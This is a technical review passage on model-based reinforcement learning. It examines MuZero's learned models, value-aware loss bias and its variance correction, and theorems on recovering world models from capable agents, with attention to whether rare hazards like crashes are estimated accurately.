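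Many of those 256 sequences are ones no sensible policy would choose, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They used each saved model to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points in training. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits planning, since a deeper search won't find a good policy if the model assigns it a low value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because rewards hardly differ between policies within five steps. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the effect was stronger.

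Models from late in training were also less accurate about early policies than about their own. This may matter more for estimating risk. An untrained lander presumably crashes often, but the agent stores only its latest 500 games, so it has probably discarded the early ones by the end of training.

### How the policy prior protects the search

MuZero's search is guided by the policy network's action probabilities, which He and colleagues call the policy prior. To see what the prior contributes, they also ran searches that gave all actions equal probabilities, which they call "free search". In addition, they replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of the search tree with random simulations in the learned model. They ran the same searches in the true simulator for comparison.

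In Cart Pole, free search in the learned model worked somewhat, but much less well than in the simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the policy prior restored and enough simulations, search in the learned model did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the gain was small compared with the gain from searching in the simulator. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy network.

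Breakout is weaker evidence against the model, because removing the prior there did not widen the gap more for the learned model than for the simulator. The test is also harsh, because random simulations consist mostly of unfamiliar action sequences. In Lunar Lander, they could run for up to 128 steps, although the model had trained on only ten.

The policy prior can keep the search from acting on the model's errors. Suppose the model correctly predicts a return of 0.6 for action A but wrongly predicts 0.9 for action B. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.98 and B only 0.02, because B did badly in real games. If the search counts the return of an untried action as 0, MuZero's selection formula first tries B after about 640 simulations. MuZero runs only 50 per move in Atari, so the error never affects its choice. If both actions had equal probabilities, the search would try B on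 the fourth simulation and then spend most of the remaining ones on it.

He et al. checked this explanation in Cart Pole, using agents early in training. When the search used the policy prior, it stayed closer to the policy network's choices, and the model's errors on the simulated sequences were smaller.

The prior also protects against errors in the value network. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, kept MuZero's value network but replaced its search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the true simulator. In the puzzle game Sokoban, trying each of the five moves once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy network. Errors in the transition model can't explain that result, because the simulator has none.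 Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network is least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes.

This protection can fail when the search is large enough. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, then varied the number of simulations. More simulations improved play in 9×9 Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate along deep branches, but a large search also reaches more of the actions that the prior would otherwise exclude.

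Guei and colleagues found that MuZero can also tolerate an inaccurate model because its search averages many predicted values. In Go, overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out, so the averages were much more accurate than single predictions. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in one direction. A model that always misses a certain hazard also errs in one direction, so running more simulations wouldn't correct its risk estimate.

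Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, found a similar problem in TD-MPC2, this time in the value network. TD-MPC2's planner chooses the real actions, but the value network estimates the value of a separate learned policy. These estimates were too high by 15% for a simple one-legged robot, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid. When the researchers added a penalty that keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions, the agent did much better, especially on humanoid tasks.

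*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports the opposite error. When TD-MPC2 was trained without its planner, its value network greatly underestimated the value of a much stronger policy from another agent. Training with the planner reduced the error because the planner also tries many random actions. A fixed safety margin would not reliably correct the estimate, since unfamiliar behaviour can make it too high or too low.

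When the agent rarely swerves, the policy prior does not help a safety team predict what would happen if the vehicle swerved.

### Unseen levels and new tasks

He et al. studied one algorithm in deterministic environments. They left out the additional losses that later systems use, and suggested that models trained with such losses might generalise better when data are limited.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested three self-supervised losses. The reconstruction loss compares predicted images with real ones. The contrastive loss trains the model to pick out the encoding of the real future image from a set of others. The self-predictive loss is much like EfficientZero's consistency loss.

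The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent trained on a limited number of levels for 30 million frames, then played unseen ones. Scores are normalised so that 0 is roughly the lowest possible result in each game and 1 is roughly the highest.

Trained on 500 levels, plain MuZero scored 0.72 on those levels and 0.50 on unseen ones. The self-predictive loss raised the score on unseen levels to 0.64, the contrastive loss to 0.63 and the reconstruction loss to 0.57. The result for the reconstruction loss is the least certain, since its runs ranged from 0.54 to 0.75.

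The averages hide large differences between games. In Jumper, each of the three losses raised the score on unseen levels from 0.32 to above 0.7, while in Dodgeball the contrastive loss lowered it from 0.77 to 0.29. In Chaser, decoded images showed that the reconstruction loss helped the model track the character's position five steps ahead, which plain MuZero failed to do. But the score stayed at 0.24, whereas each of the other two losses raised it to 0.89.

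Anand and colleagues also compared MuZero with a similar agent that had no multi-step model and did not plan. On unseen levels, this agent scored 0.36 and MuZero scored 0.50. Training the agent to learn a five-step model, still without planning, raised its score to 0.45, closing most of the gap. This fits a speculation by He and colleagues that MuZero's model helps mainly by improving how the network represents values and policies internally.

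The additional losses did not help on new tasks. The researchers trained agents to perform either 10 or 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, then tested them on tasks with different reward functions.

| Success rate on new tasks | Plain MuZero | Reconstruction | Contrastive | Self-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on 10 tasks | 26.5% | 25.0% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| After training on 45 tasks | 17.7% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |

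Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low success rates. The data came from agents pursuing the old tasks, and MuZero's loss may have biased the model toward features that mattered for those tasks. The agent also had to discover what the new reward was. That last difficulty would remain even with a perfect transition model, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the models had learned the arm's physics.

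### Weak losses and narrow data

MuZero's model may evaluate unseen policies poorly because its loss constrains it too weakly, since many different models can give the right values. The training data may also contain too few of the relevant actions. The Delft experiments can't separate these explanations, because every agent used the same loss and learned from its own play. Even a loss that trained the model to predict every pixel would not penalise errors on action sequences that never appear in the data.

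Anand and colleagues' Procgen experiments are more informative because they varied both the loss and the number of training levels. The table shows scores on unseen levels.

| Training levels | Plain MuZero | Reconstruction | Contrastive | Self-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

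With ten training levels, the best additional loss raises the score by only 0.06, while moving to unlimited levels without changing the loss raises it by 0.61. An additional loss therefore can't make up for very narrow data. It still helps when the data are varied, since the reconstruction loss raises the score from 0.68 to 0.93 with unlimited levels. Agents trained on unlimited levels do about as well on unseen levels as in training, so this gain probably reflects better learning overall rather than better generalisation.

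The results for 10 and 100 levels come from single runs, and those for unlimited levels come from one or two. They measure the whole agent, including its policy and value networks, not just its model. Adding levels also does not necessarily add unusual actions.

Evidence from 2026 shows that narrow data can cause failures even when the loss is demanding. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain how this can happen. If recordings come from a policy π, a model can ignore the action it receives and predict the average outcome of the policy's usual choices:

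Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a).

Where the policy always takes the same action, a model can ignore the action and still predict the recorded data exactly. For example, if every recorded driver brakes for cyclists, a model that always predicts the result of braking has no error in those situations, but it would make the same prediction for a vehicle that keeps going.

Nam and colleagues trained models on expert recordings of four tasks and tested them on new goals that combined familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. In one task, for example, the agent originally had to push a block to a target, but the new goal was to avoid the block. Models that predict images and models that predict latent vectors both had trouble with the new goals. Where the experts' behaviour was most predictable, substituting a different action also changed the models' predictions less.

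The most useful comparison involved models that received the true state and had to predict the whole next state, so neither a weak loss nor a poor image encoder can explain their errors. They planned well when the agent moved through free space. On tasks that required touching objects, they planned worse, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Collisions also involve contact, which suggests that crash estimates based on recordings of careful driving may be unreliable.

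*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) changed only the training data, keeping the model and its loss fixed. Both training sets contained the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 episodes from a robot policy. The added episodes came from an early version of the policy with more varied behaviour in one set, and from the final version in the other. The model trained on the more varied data predicted better at every horizon on both tasks. The test episodes came from many versions of the policy, which probably favoured the varied data, but evaluating an unfamiliar policy requires that kind of breadth.

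Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a large image-prediction model trained on 200 simulated tasks. On ten unseen tasks, a planner using this model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then gave the model 50 more recordings per task. Recordings of random actions made its image predictions far more accurate but lowered the planning score to 0.23. The same number of recordings from experts or human players raised the score to 0.36. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, but the comparison suggests that the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

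Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors come mainly from poor data coverage. Their experiments support coverage as a major cause, but they did not compare types of loss, and the Procgen results suggest that the loss matters too.

They also found warning signs of inaccurate predictions that a user can compute without knowing the true outcome. One is how much the model's predictions vary when it starts from different random noise. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, this variation correlated at about −0.8 with the accuracy of the predicted images. But the sequences came from the training tasks, so this measure may be less reliable for a policy that takes the model into new situations.

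## Bias in value-aware losses with stochastic models, 2025

In 2025, Voelcker and colleagues proved that the losses behind IterVAML and MuZero can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one if the model is stochastic, even with unlimited data. More varied data would correct many of the errors found in tests of MuZero, but not this fault in the loss itself. A stochastic model gives probabilities for several next states, and training draws random samples from it, whereas a deterministic model, such as MuZero's, predicts a single next state.

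### One formula for several methods

Voelcker and colleagues write these losses as one formula with two settings, m and b. Starting from a recorded state, the model runs for m steps and reaches a predicted state ŝₘ. The recording reaches the real state sₘ after the same m steps, then supplies b more rewards. The loss compares the value of the predicted state with a target from the recording:

loss(m, b) = ( v(ŝₘ) − [ r_m + γr_{m+1} + … + γᵇ⁻¹r_{m+b−1} + γᵇ v̄(s_{m+b}) ] )².

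Here v̄ is a slowly updated copy of the value function, and training treats everything in the square brackets as fixed. If b is 0, the brackets contain only v̄(sₘ).

With m = 1 and b = 0, this is IterVAML's loss, except that it uses one random sample from the model instead of the exact average. MuZero uses m ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, and its original Atari version used m up to 5 and b = 10. TD-MPC uses b = 1. With m = 0, the loss no longer uses the model and becomes temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn a value function directly from recorded transitions.

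When b = 0, the target contains no rewards, so the loss can train a model but not a value function. When b ≥ 1, it can train both, which is why MuZero needs only one loss for the two.

### What makes a loss calibrated

Researchers want to minimise the squared error in a model's expected next value. Computing this loss requires an exact average over everything the model might predict, which is rarely practical with a neural network, so algorithms instead minimise a loss computed from samples.

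A substitute loss is calibrated if its minimisers also minimise the intended loss whenever the function class contains perfect solutions. It is uncalibrated if this fails for even one environment and one such class, so an uncalibrated loss may still work well in many cases. This differs from conformal calibration, which sets a decision threshold from held-out data.

To see where the sampled loss goes wrong, take one next state drawn from the model and one from the recording. Their values can differ because the model's average is wrong, because the model's sample happens to lie away from the model's average, or because the recorded state lies away from the true average. The two draws are independent, so the cross terms average to zero when the difference is squared:

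average sampled loss = ( E_p̂[v] − E_p[v] )² + Var_p̂(v) + Var_p(v).

The first term is the intended loss. The second is the variance of value under the model, which training can reduce by making the model more certain than it should be. The third comes from the randomness of the environment and is the same for every model.

### The bias in the three-outcome example

As before, A, B and a crash are worth 10, 5 and 0. The table leaves out the environment's variance, which would add 11 to every score.

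| Model (A, B, crash) | Expected value | Wanted loss | Variance under the model | Sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 7 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| No crashes (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Crashes tripled (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 7 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Certain of B (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The model that is certain of B has the lowest loss of all possible models, but its crash probability is 0 and its expected value is 5 instead of 7. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the wrong expected value, even though that is the property the loss was meant to fit.

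The score equals 9P(A) + 4P(B) + 49P(crash), where each coefficient is the squared distance between that outcome's value and the true average of 7. So the model with the lowest score puts all its probability on B, the outcome closest to the average. Crashes add the most to the score because their value is furthest from the average.

Lowering the value of a crash helped with the exact value-aware loss, but it makes this problem worse. If a crash is worth −100, the true expected value is −3. The true model scores 1,051, while the model that assigns probability 1 to B scores only 64 and still predicts a value of 5.

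Averaging k samples from the model before comparing values divides the variance term by k. The best model's expected value is 6.5 with two samples, 6.83 with four, and 6.99 with a hundred. But its crash probability is exactly 0 in every case, because the loss still selects the model with the least variance among those with the same expected value. Checking only the values at a hundred samples would therefore miss the problem.

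### The variance correction

A similar bias in older methods for learning values, known as the double-sampling problem, is hard to remove because it requires a second independent outcome from the same real state. Here the extra samples come from the learned model, which can generate as many as needed. Voelcker and colleagues therefore estimate the variance from those samples and subtract it:

corrected loss = ( average of v over k model samples − v(s′) )² − (sample variance of v) / k.

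On average, this loss equals the desired loss plus the environment's constant variance, so it is calibrated. The method is called calibrated value-aware model learning (CVAML) and needs at least two samples.

The variance estimate has to be divided by k before it is subtracted, as it is in the paper's proof. The formula in the main text omits this division and so subtracts too much when there are more than two samples. With four samples in the three-outcome example, the main-text formula would reward variance and select a model with an expected value of 6.33 and a crash probability of 0.37.

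The corrected version gives the same score to every model with an expected value of 7. It no longer pushes models towards certainty, but the crash probability can again be anything from 0 to 0.3, because the loss fits only the expected value.

### A second bias, in the value function

MuZero's loss also trains the value function, and this part fails with a stochastic model, even a perfect one. Suppose a perfect model samples A, which is worth 10, but the recorded vehicle crashed. The loss then pushes the value of A towards the crash's value of 0, although outcomes with the same starting point can have different values.

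Because the draws are independent, A, B and the crash are all compared with the same mixture of targets, whose average is 7. If vehicles reach these states only from this one starting point, and the targets are fixed at 10, 5 and 0, the loss is smallest when all three states are valued at 7. Adding an ordinary temporal-difference term with equal weight moves the values to 8.5, 6 and 3.5, so the crash is still valued far above its target of 0.

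Subtracting the variance doesn't solve this problem because it only makes the average over the three states right. Values of 4 for A, 10 for B and 10 for a crash also average 7, and an agent with those values would rather crash than reach A. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a separate temporal-difference loss. Their plain-language summary describes the two biases as predictions that are too confident and values that are too smooth.

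The paper also compares the methods in deterministic and stochastic environments. Model-free temporal-difference learning is calibrated in both. The paper lists IterVAML's and MuZero's losses as calibrated in both if the model is deterministic, but in neither if the model is stochastic. The variance correction fixes this for IterVAML, which trains only the model, but MuZero's loss remains unsuitable for training the value function.

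The proof doesn't fully support one of these classifications, because it excludes deterministic environments. In those environments, the true model has no variance, so no other model can have a lower sampled IterVAML loss. The bias can still cause problems there if the model class can't represent deterministic transitions, or if training begins with a very random model.

### Tests on random problems

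Voelcker and colleagues first tested the losses on Garnet problems, which are small, randomly generated environments. Each environment had 50 states, and each state could lead to 10 randomly chosen successors. A temperature setting controlled how random the transitions were, from almost all the probability on one successor to about 0.1 on each. The researchers also limited how complex the model's transition probabilities could be.

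The experiments used a fixed policy and the true rewards, and measured the squared error of the learned value function across 1,000 problems per setting. The comparison included a model trained to minimise the KL divergence.

In nearly deterministic problems, the correction did not help the IterVAML-style loss, because the models could also become nearly deterministic and still be accurate. Even a little randomness in the problem made this impossible, and the advantage of the corrected losses grew as the randomness increased. Outside the deterministic problems, CVAML reliably gave the lowest value error.

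The uncorrected MuZero-style loss performed poorly even in deterministic problems. The models began training with nearly uniform predictions, and the value function became too smooth before the models could improve. The corrected version also performed poorly when there was little randomness, because it smoothed the values faster than it reduced the model's variance. This supports the advice to train the value function separately.

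These experiments match the theory well, but they measure only the fitted property. A further test used a small grid with a cliff, where the agent also had to improve its policy. The results were similar, except for an unexpected result with the uncorrected MuZero-style loss when the grid was nearly deterministic. The reported results were returns, which don't show whether the models predicted the probability of a fall correctly.

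### Tests on humanoid and dog tasks

The larger experiments used three humanoid tasks and four dog tasks from the simulated-robot DeepMind Control Suite. The agent was based on TD-MPC. In the agent's stochastic version, the dynamics function output a mean and a variance for each of 512 latent variables. The researchers compared MuZero-style and IterVAML-style losses, with and without the correction, looking one step ahead. The paper gives the number of random seeds as 20 in the text but 30 in the captions.

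On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-style agent but made less difference to the IterVAML-style one. This fits the theory, because only the MuZero-style loss also trains the value function. The correction had less effect on the dog tasks. Across the experiments, the IterVAML-style losses did better than the MuZero-style ones.

Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that random predictions make it harder for the value function to exploit errors in the model. On the humanoid tasks, a deterministic model with an IterVAML-style loss did best overall. A deterministic simulator can't test how well the correction works in random environments, so the evidence for that comes from the small problems.

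For the IterVAML-style loss, the correction made the models' predictions noticeably more spread out, as intended, but hardly changed the error in expected value. The wider spread was not necessarily more accurate. An auxiliary loss, rather than the corrected value loss, trains the spread by maximizing the likelihood of the real next latent vector under the model.

Agents needed both the auxiliary loss and the corrected value-aware loss on the humanoid tasks, and failed when trained with only one of them.

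### When one predicted state is enough

A deterministic model avoids the variance problem because its predictions have no variance. Oh and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that a deterministic latent model could be enough for planning in a random environment. They suggested that training on values might let the latent space represent different possible futures more flexibly. Voelcker and colleagues settled the question for one-step prediction by proving that a single predicted state can match the expected next value, so the model doesn't have to represent different futures.

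The expected next value must lie between the lowest and highest state values. In a connected state space (one that isn't split into separate pieces), a continuous value function takes every value in between, so some state has exactly the expected value. The proof also assumes that transition probabilities change continuously and that the encoder loses no information. It uses a standard theorem to show that a single function can map every starting state to a next state with the expected value.

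The three-outcome example would need a range of intermediate states to meet these conditions. A deterministic model restricted to its three states can do no better than B.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it may be hard to learn. The consistency loss can also push the model towards a different prediction. Suppose the latent vector is a single number z, equal to 4 for A, 1 for B and 0 for a crash, and the value is 5√z. The value-aware loss requires z = 1.96, which has value 7. The consistency loss is smallest at the average latent number, z = 2.4, which has value 7.75. The two losses are guaranteed to agree only if the value is a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant.

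The result also covers only one step. Suppose a vehicle drives on and an obstacle appears on the left or right with equal probability. Steering away from it is worth 10, and steering into it is worth 0. A vehicle that looks before steering always receives 10, so a deterministic model can correctly predict a single state worth 10.

If the recorded drivers steered at random, a model trained to predict the value after two actions would learn that "drive on, then steer left" and "drive on, then steer right" are each worth 5 on average. A planner that looks two steps ahead would therefore value driving on at 5 and reject it in favour of another route worth 8. A stochastic model can represent both obstacles, so the planner can choose the best response to each.

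Board games have the same structure if the program treats its opponent as part of the environment. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, used learned codes to represent the different possible effects of an action. In chess set up this way, their system beat a version of MuZero trained on recorded games. Antonoglou and colleagues, who developed Stochastic MuZero, add that an environment can appear random because the agent sees only part of it, or because it is too complex for the agent to model fully. Voelcker and colleagues note that Stochastic MuZero trains its codes with a biased estimate of the gradient, which makes it harder to determine what the model ultimately fits when trained with this loss.

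### What a single prediction leaves out

A deterministic model that predicts a state worth 7 gets the mean right, but its variance is 0 instead of 11, and the average over its worst 10% of outcomes is 7 instead of 0. A developer who needs the variance or the crash probability would have to add outputs for them before training.

Control performance may not reveal that a model leaves out possible futures. *Valdi* (Lindenberg and Chitta, 2026) replaced the deterministic dynamics of a TD-MPC-style agent with a diffusion model, which generates predictions by removing random noise. The test was a car-racing game where the agent can't see the track ahead, so the same actions can lead to different views. With one noise-removal step, the diffusion model matched the deterministic one, but it usually predicted only one continuation of the track. More steps produced much more varied futures and slightly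 worse driving. The difference in driving was within the variation between the two training runs, so the experiment gives little evidence that variety itself does harm, but it does show that an agent can drive equally well with a model that leaves out most of the possible futures.

The spread matters much more when the task is to estimate a risk. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) simulates a robot that may pass above or below an obstacle after the same action. The models learned to predict the robot's path over 12 steps, not its value. The deterministic model's estimate of the failure probability was off by 46 percentage points on average, compared with 35 for a single bell-shaped distribution and 3 for a mixture of several.

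Huang then used one trained mixture model to plan in two ways. When the planner used only the average path, the robot collided in 55.6% of trials, because an average of two routes can look safe when one of them hits the obstacle. When the planner averaged the cost over the whole distribution, the collision rate fell to 0.25%. A planner using the single bell-shaped distribution had no collisions, but its paths were about 25% longer because that model also gave probability to the space between the two routes.

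A deterministic model trained only on value could avoid the planner's mistake, as the value-based model did in the maze game with moving goals. But unlike the mixture model, it would not let a user compute a collision probability after training.

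## How many goals determine the whole model, 2025 to 2026

Some theorists work in the opposite direction, starting with an agent that does well at many goals and asking how much it must have learned about its environment. If success at enough goals guaranteed an accurate transition model, properties the model wasn't fitted to match would be less of a worry in a very capable agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They suggest extracting a model from a capable agent and using it to check whether plans are safe.

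### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next time step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of these simple goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

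The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest probability that any policy can achieve).

If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time. The agent doesn't need to contain an explicit model, and it can be trained in any way. But the environment must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from every state to every other. The agent must also observe the full state and act deterministically.

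Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a goal that involves trying this action N times, returning to s after each attempt. The agent can achieve the goal in two ways:

- Signal "left" with its opening action, and then have at most k of the N attempts lead to s′.
- Signal "right", and then have more than k of them lead to s′.

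The agent can't control how the attempts turn out, so a perfect agent signals whichever result is more likely. As the observer raises k from 0 to N, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at the median number of successes, which is close to Np.

With p = 0.1 and N = 50, the probability of at most 4 successes is 0.43, and of at most 5 is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore signals "right" for k = 4 and "left" for k = 5, and the observer estimates p as 5/50 = 0.1. The earlier vehicle that could park for a certain reward revealed its crash estimate in much the same way.

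Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the signal adds one, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Deeper goals therefore give more accurate estimates. The failure rate δ matters less, since raising it from 0 to 0.9 makes the bound only about 3.2 times as large. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small set of either-or goals about the transition in question, not at every goal of depth n.

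### Why a rare hazard stays undetermined

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and goals of depth 101, which allow 50 attempts, the bound guarantees that the estimate of a transition probability of 0.1 is within about 0.042 of the true value. For a hazard with probability 0.001, the bound allows an error of up to about 0.0045, which is more than four times the true value. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the hazard's true probability would require a depth of about 200,000.

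The bound is cautious, so this example calculates the observer's estimate directly. A hazard with probability 0.001 per attempt has a 95% chance of not occurring in 50 attempts. A perfect agent therefore signals "at most 0" from the start, and the observer's estimate is 0. The agent would make the same choices for any probability below 0.014. The hazard becomes more likely than not to occur only at 693 attempts, a depth of 1,387. At smaller depths, these choices are the same with or without the hazard.

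Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that sometimes fails, or that handles only goals of limited depth, may not have to learn low-probability transitions. They find this intuitive because such an agent can manage with a sparse model of common events. But for a safety team, the rare events may be the most important part of the model.

Other goals could reveal more at the same depth. Suppose another action works like a fair coin. The observer could let the agent choose between causing the hazard in a single attempt and getting ten heads in a row, which has probability 0.00098. A perfect agent would choose the hazard. If the coin goal required only nine heads (0.00195), the agent would choose the coin. These two choices place the hazard's probability between 0.00098 and 0.00195, a factor of two, at a depth of only 21.

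So an agent that is competent at every goal of depth 21 must encode some information about this hazard. But these goals include some at which even the best policy fails about 999 times in 1,000. Few developers would test such goals, and measuring an agent's success rate on them would take many thousands of runs.

### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of data. The observer saw only the agents' choices and used a simpler version of the either-or goals.

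| Depth setting | Average error after 500 steps | Average error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these estimates. The estimates were still fairly accurate, which suggests that good average performance can be enough in practice.

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 barely helped, probably because the observer had already recovered nearly all that the agents could have learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03.

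These agents planned with explicit transition models, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would form one.

### From one reward to many goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next state, an observer can't learn anything about the size of any single transition probability from the agent's choices. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the desired result. Its choices would be just as good if every action had the same transition probabilities, whatever those probabilities were.

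An agent that maximises one long-term reward reveals a little more. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that, if all environments are equally likely beforehand, the agent's optimal deterministic policy contains |S| log |A| bits of information about the environment, for |S| states and |A| actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, but the environment has 1,900 free transition probabilities. The policy of an agent trained on one reward, as MuZero is for each game, can therefore determine very little of the model.

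Grimm and colleagues similarly found that only the true model is value equivalent for all policies and functions. Each value-equivalence condition gives more information about the model than an agent's choice does, because it requires exact numbers to match. In the three-outcome example, two correct averages were enough to fix all three probabilities. An agent's choice shows only that one option is at least about as likely to succeed as another, so narrowing down a probability takes many such comparisons, and a rare hazard seldom changes their results.

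Agents that learn hundreds of tasks are broader than MuZero, but few of those tasks would require judging whether a particular accident will happen more than twice in a thousand attempts.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many agents choose actions partly at random, which weakens the evidence from their choices. An agent could flip a coin for every either-or goal and still achieve at least half the best possible success rate. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. The observer records which signal the agent prefers, and the error is at most

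√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,  where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The goal "at most 5 successes in 50 attempts" covers about 2.4 million possible sequences, while the simpler goals offer only two, such as one success or s failures in a row. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log N / N. However, a perfect agent would prefer a single occurrence of the 0.001 hazard only to a sequence of at least 6,905 attempts without it. With shorter sequences, the observer would again estimate the probability as 0.

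The result for stochastic policies also holds when the agent can't observe the full state. Even an agent that sees the same thing in every state can move at random after giving its signal until it has made all its attempts, because the goals have no time limit. It only needs to know which result is more likely. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

The goals must also refer to the true states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need the true probabilities. For example, if a vehicle's sensors can't detect a collision with a cyclist, goals based on the sensor readings would never test the agent's knowledge of that risk.

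*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about hidden states because its tests are based on observations. Different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance doesn't determine the transition probabilities. It does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different test results, but the memory can lack distinctions that no test depends on.

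For fully observed environments, Nayebi replaces the failure rate on every goal with an average failure rate δ̄, which is easier to measure. The theorem then bounds the average error over all transitions. One setting of its free parameter gives

average error ≤ 1.73/√N + 1.5 δ̄ + a term that shrinks like 1/N.

With 10,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 1%, this is about 0.032. Such an average can be small even when the model misses a hazard. For example, an environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 transition probabilities. If a model lowers one crash probability from 0.5 to 0 and adds the difference to the probability of a harmless outcome, the average error rises by only 0.000025.

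Nayebi points out that even exact transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened after a different action. In the earlier example, the probability of a crash is 0.05 for braking and 0.3 for swerving. Of the vehicles that swerved and crashed, the share that would also have crashed if they had braked could be anywhere from 0 to 17%. An accident investigator would also need to know how the same chance events affect the outcome of each action.

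### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent performs well at everything. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one goal falls below half the best possible rate if it has to achieve that goal 69 times in a row. Its failure rate therefore can't stay below a fixed limit as goals get deeper. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes the depth, but it makes the theorem harder to apply to rare hazards, which need very deep goals.

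Lu and colleagues instead test individual transitions. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r successes in N attempts and exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers r successes when p is below (r + 1)/(N + 1), so its choices place p between two neighbouring points on an evenly spaced scale. For transitions that pass the test, and δ below 1/2, the error is at most

[ 1/(2(N + 1)) + δp(1 − p) ] / (1 − 2δ).

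The table compares the three bounds for a perfect agent and 50 attempts.

| Bound | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.042 | 0.0045 |
| Cifuentes, stochastic policies | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

The newest bound is much tighter for common transitions but looser for those with a probability below about 1/(4N). For the 0.001 hazard, the new method's estimate would be 0.0098, almost ten times the true value, and the transition would still pass. To guarantee an error of at most 0.0001, the method needs about 5,000 attempts, or a depth of 10,000.

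A more basic limitation is that the tester must already know a transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it, because a transition passes only if that probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues suggest getting it from a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements. The method can then show where an agent's behaviour is consistent with these probabilities, but it can't discover an unknown crash probability. The check also removes many poor estimates, which partly explains why the remaining ones are accurate.

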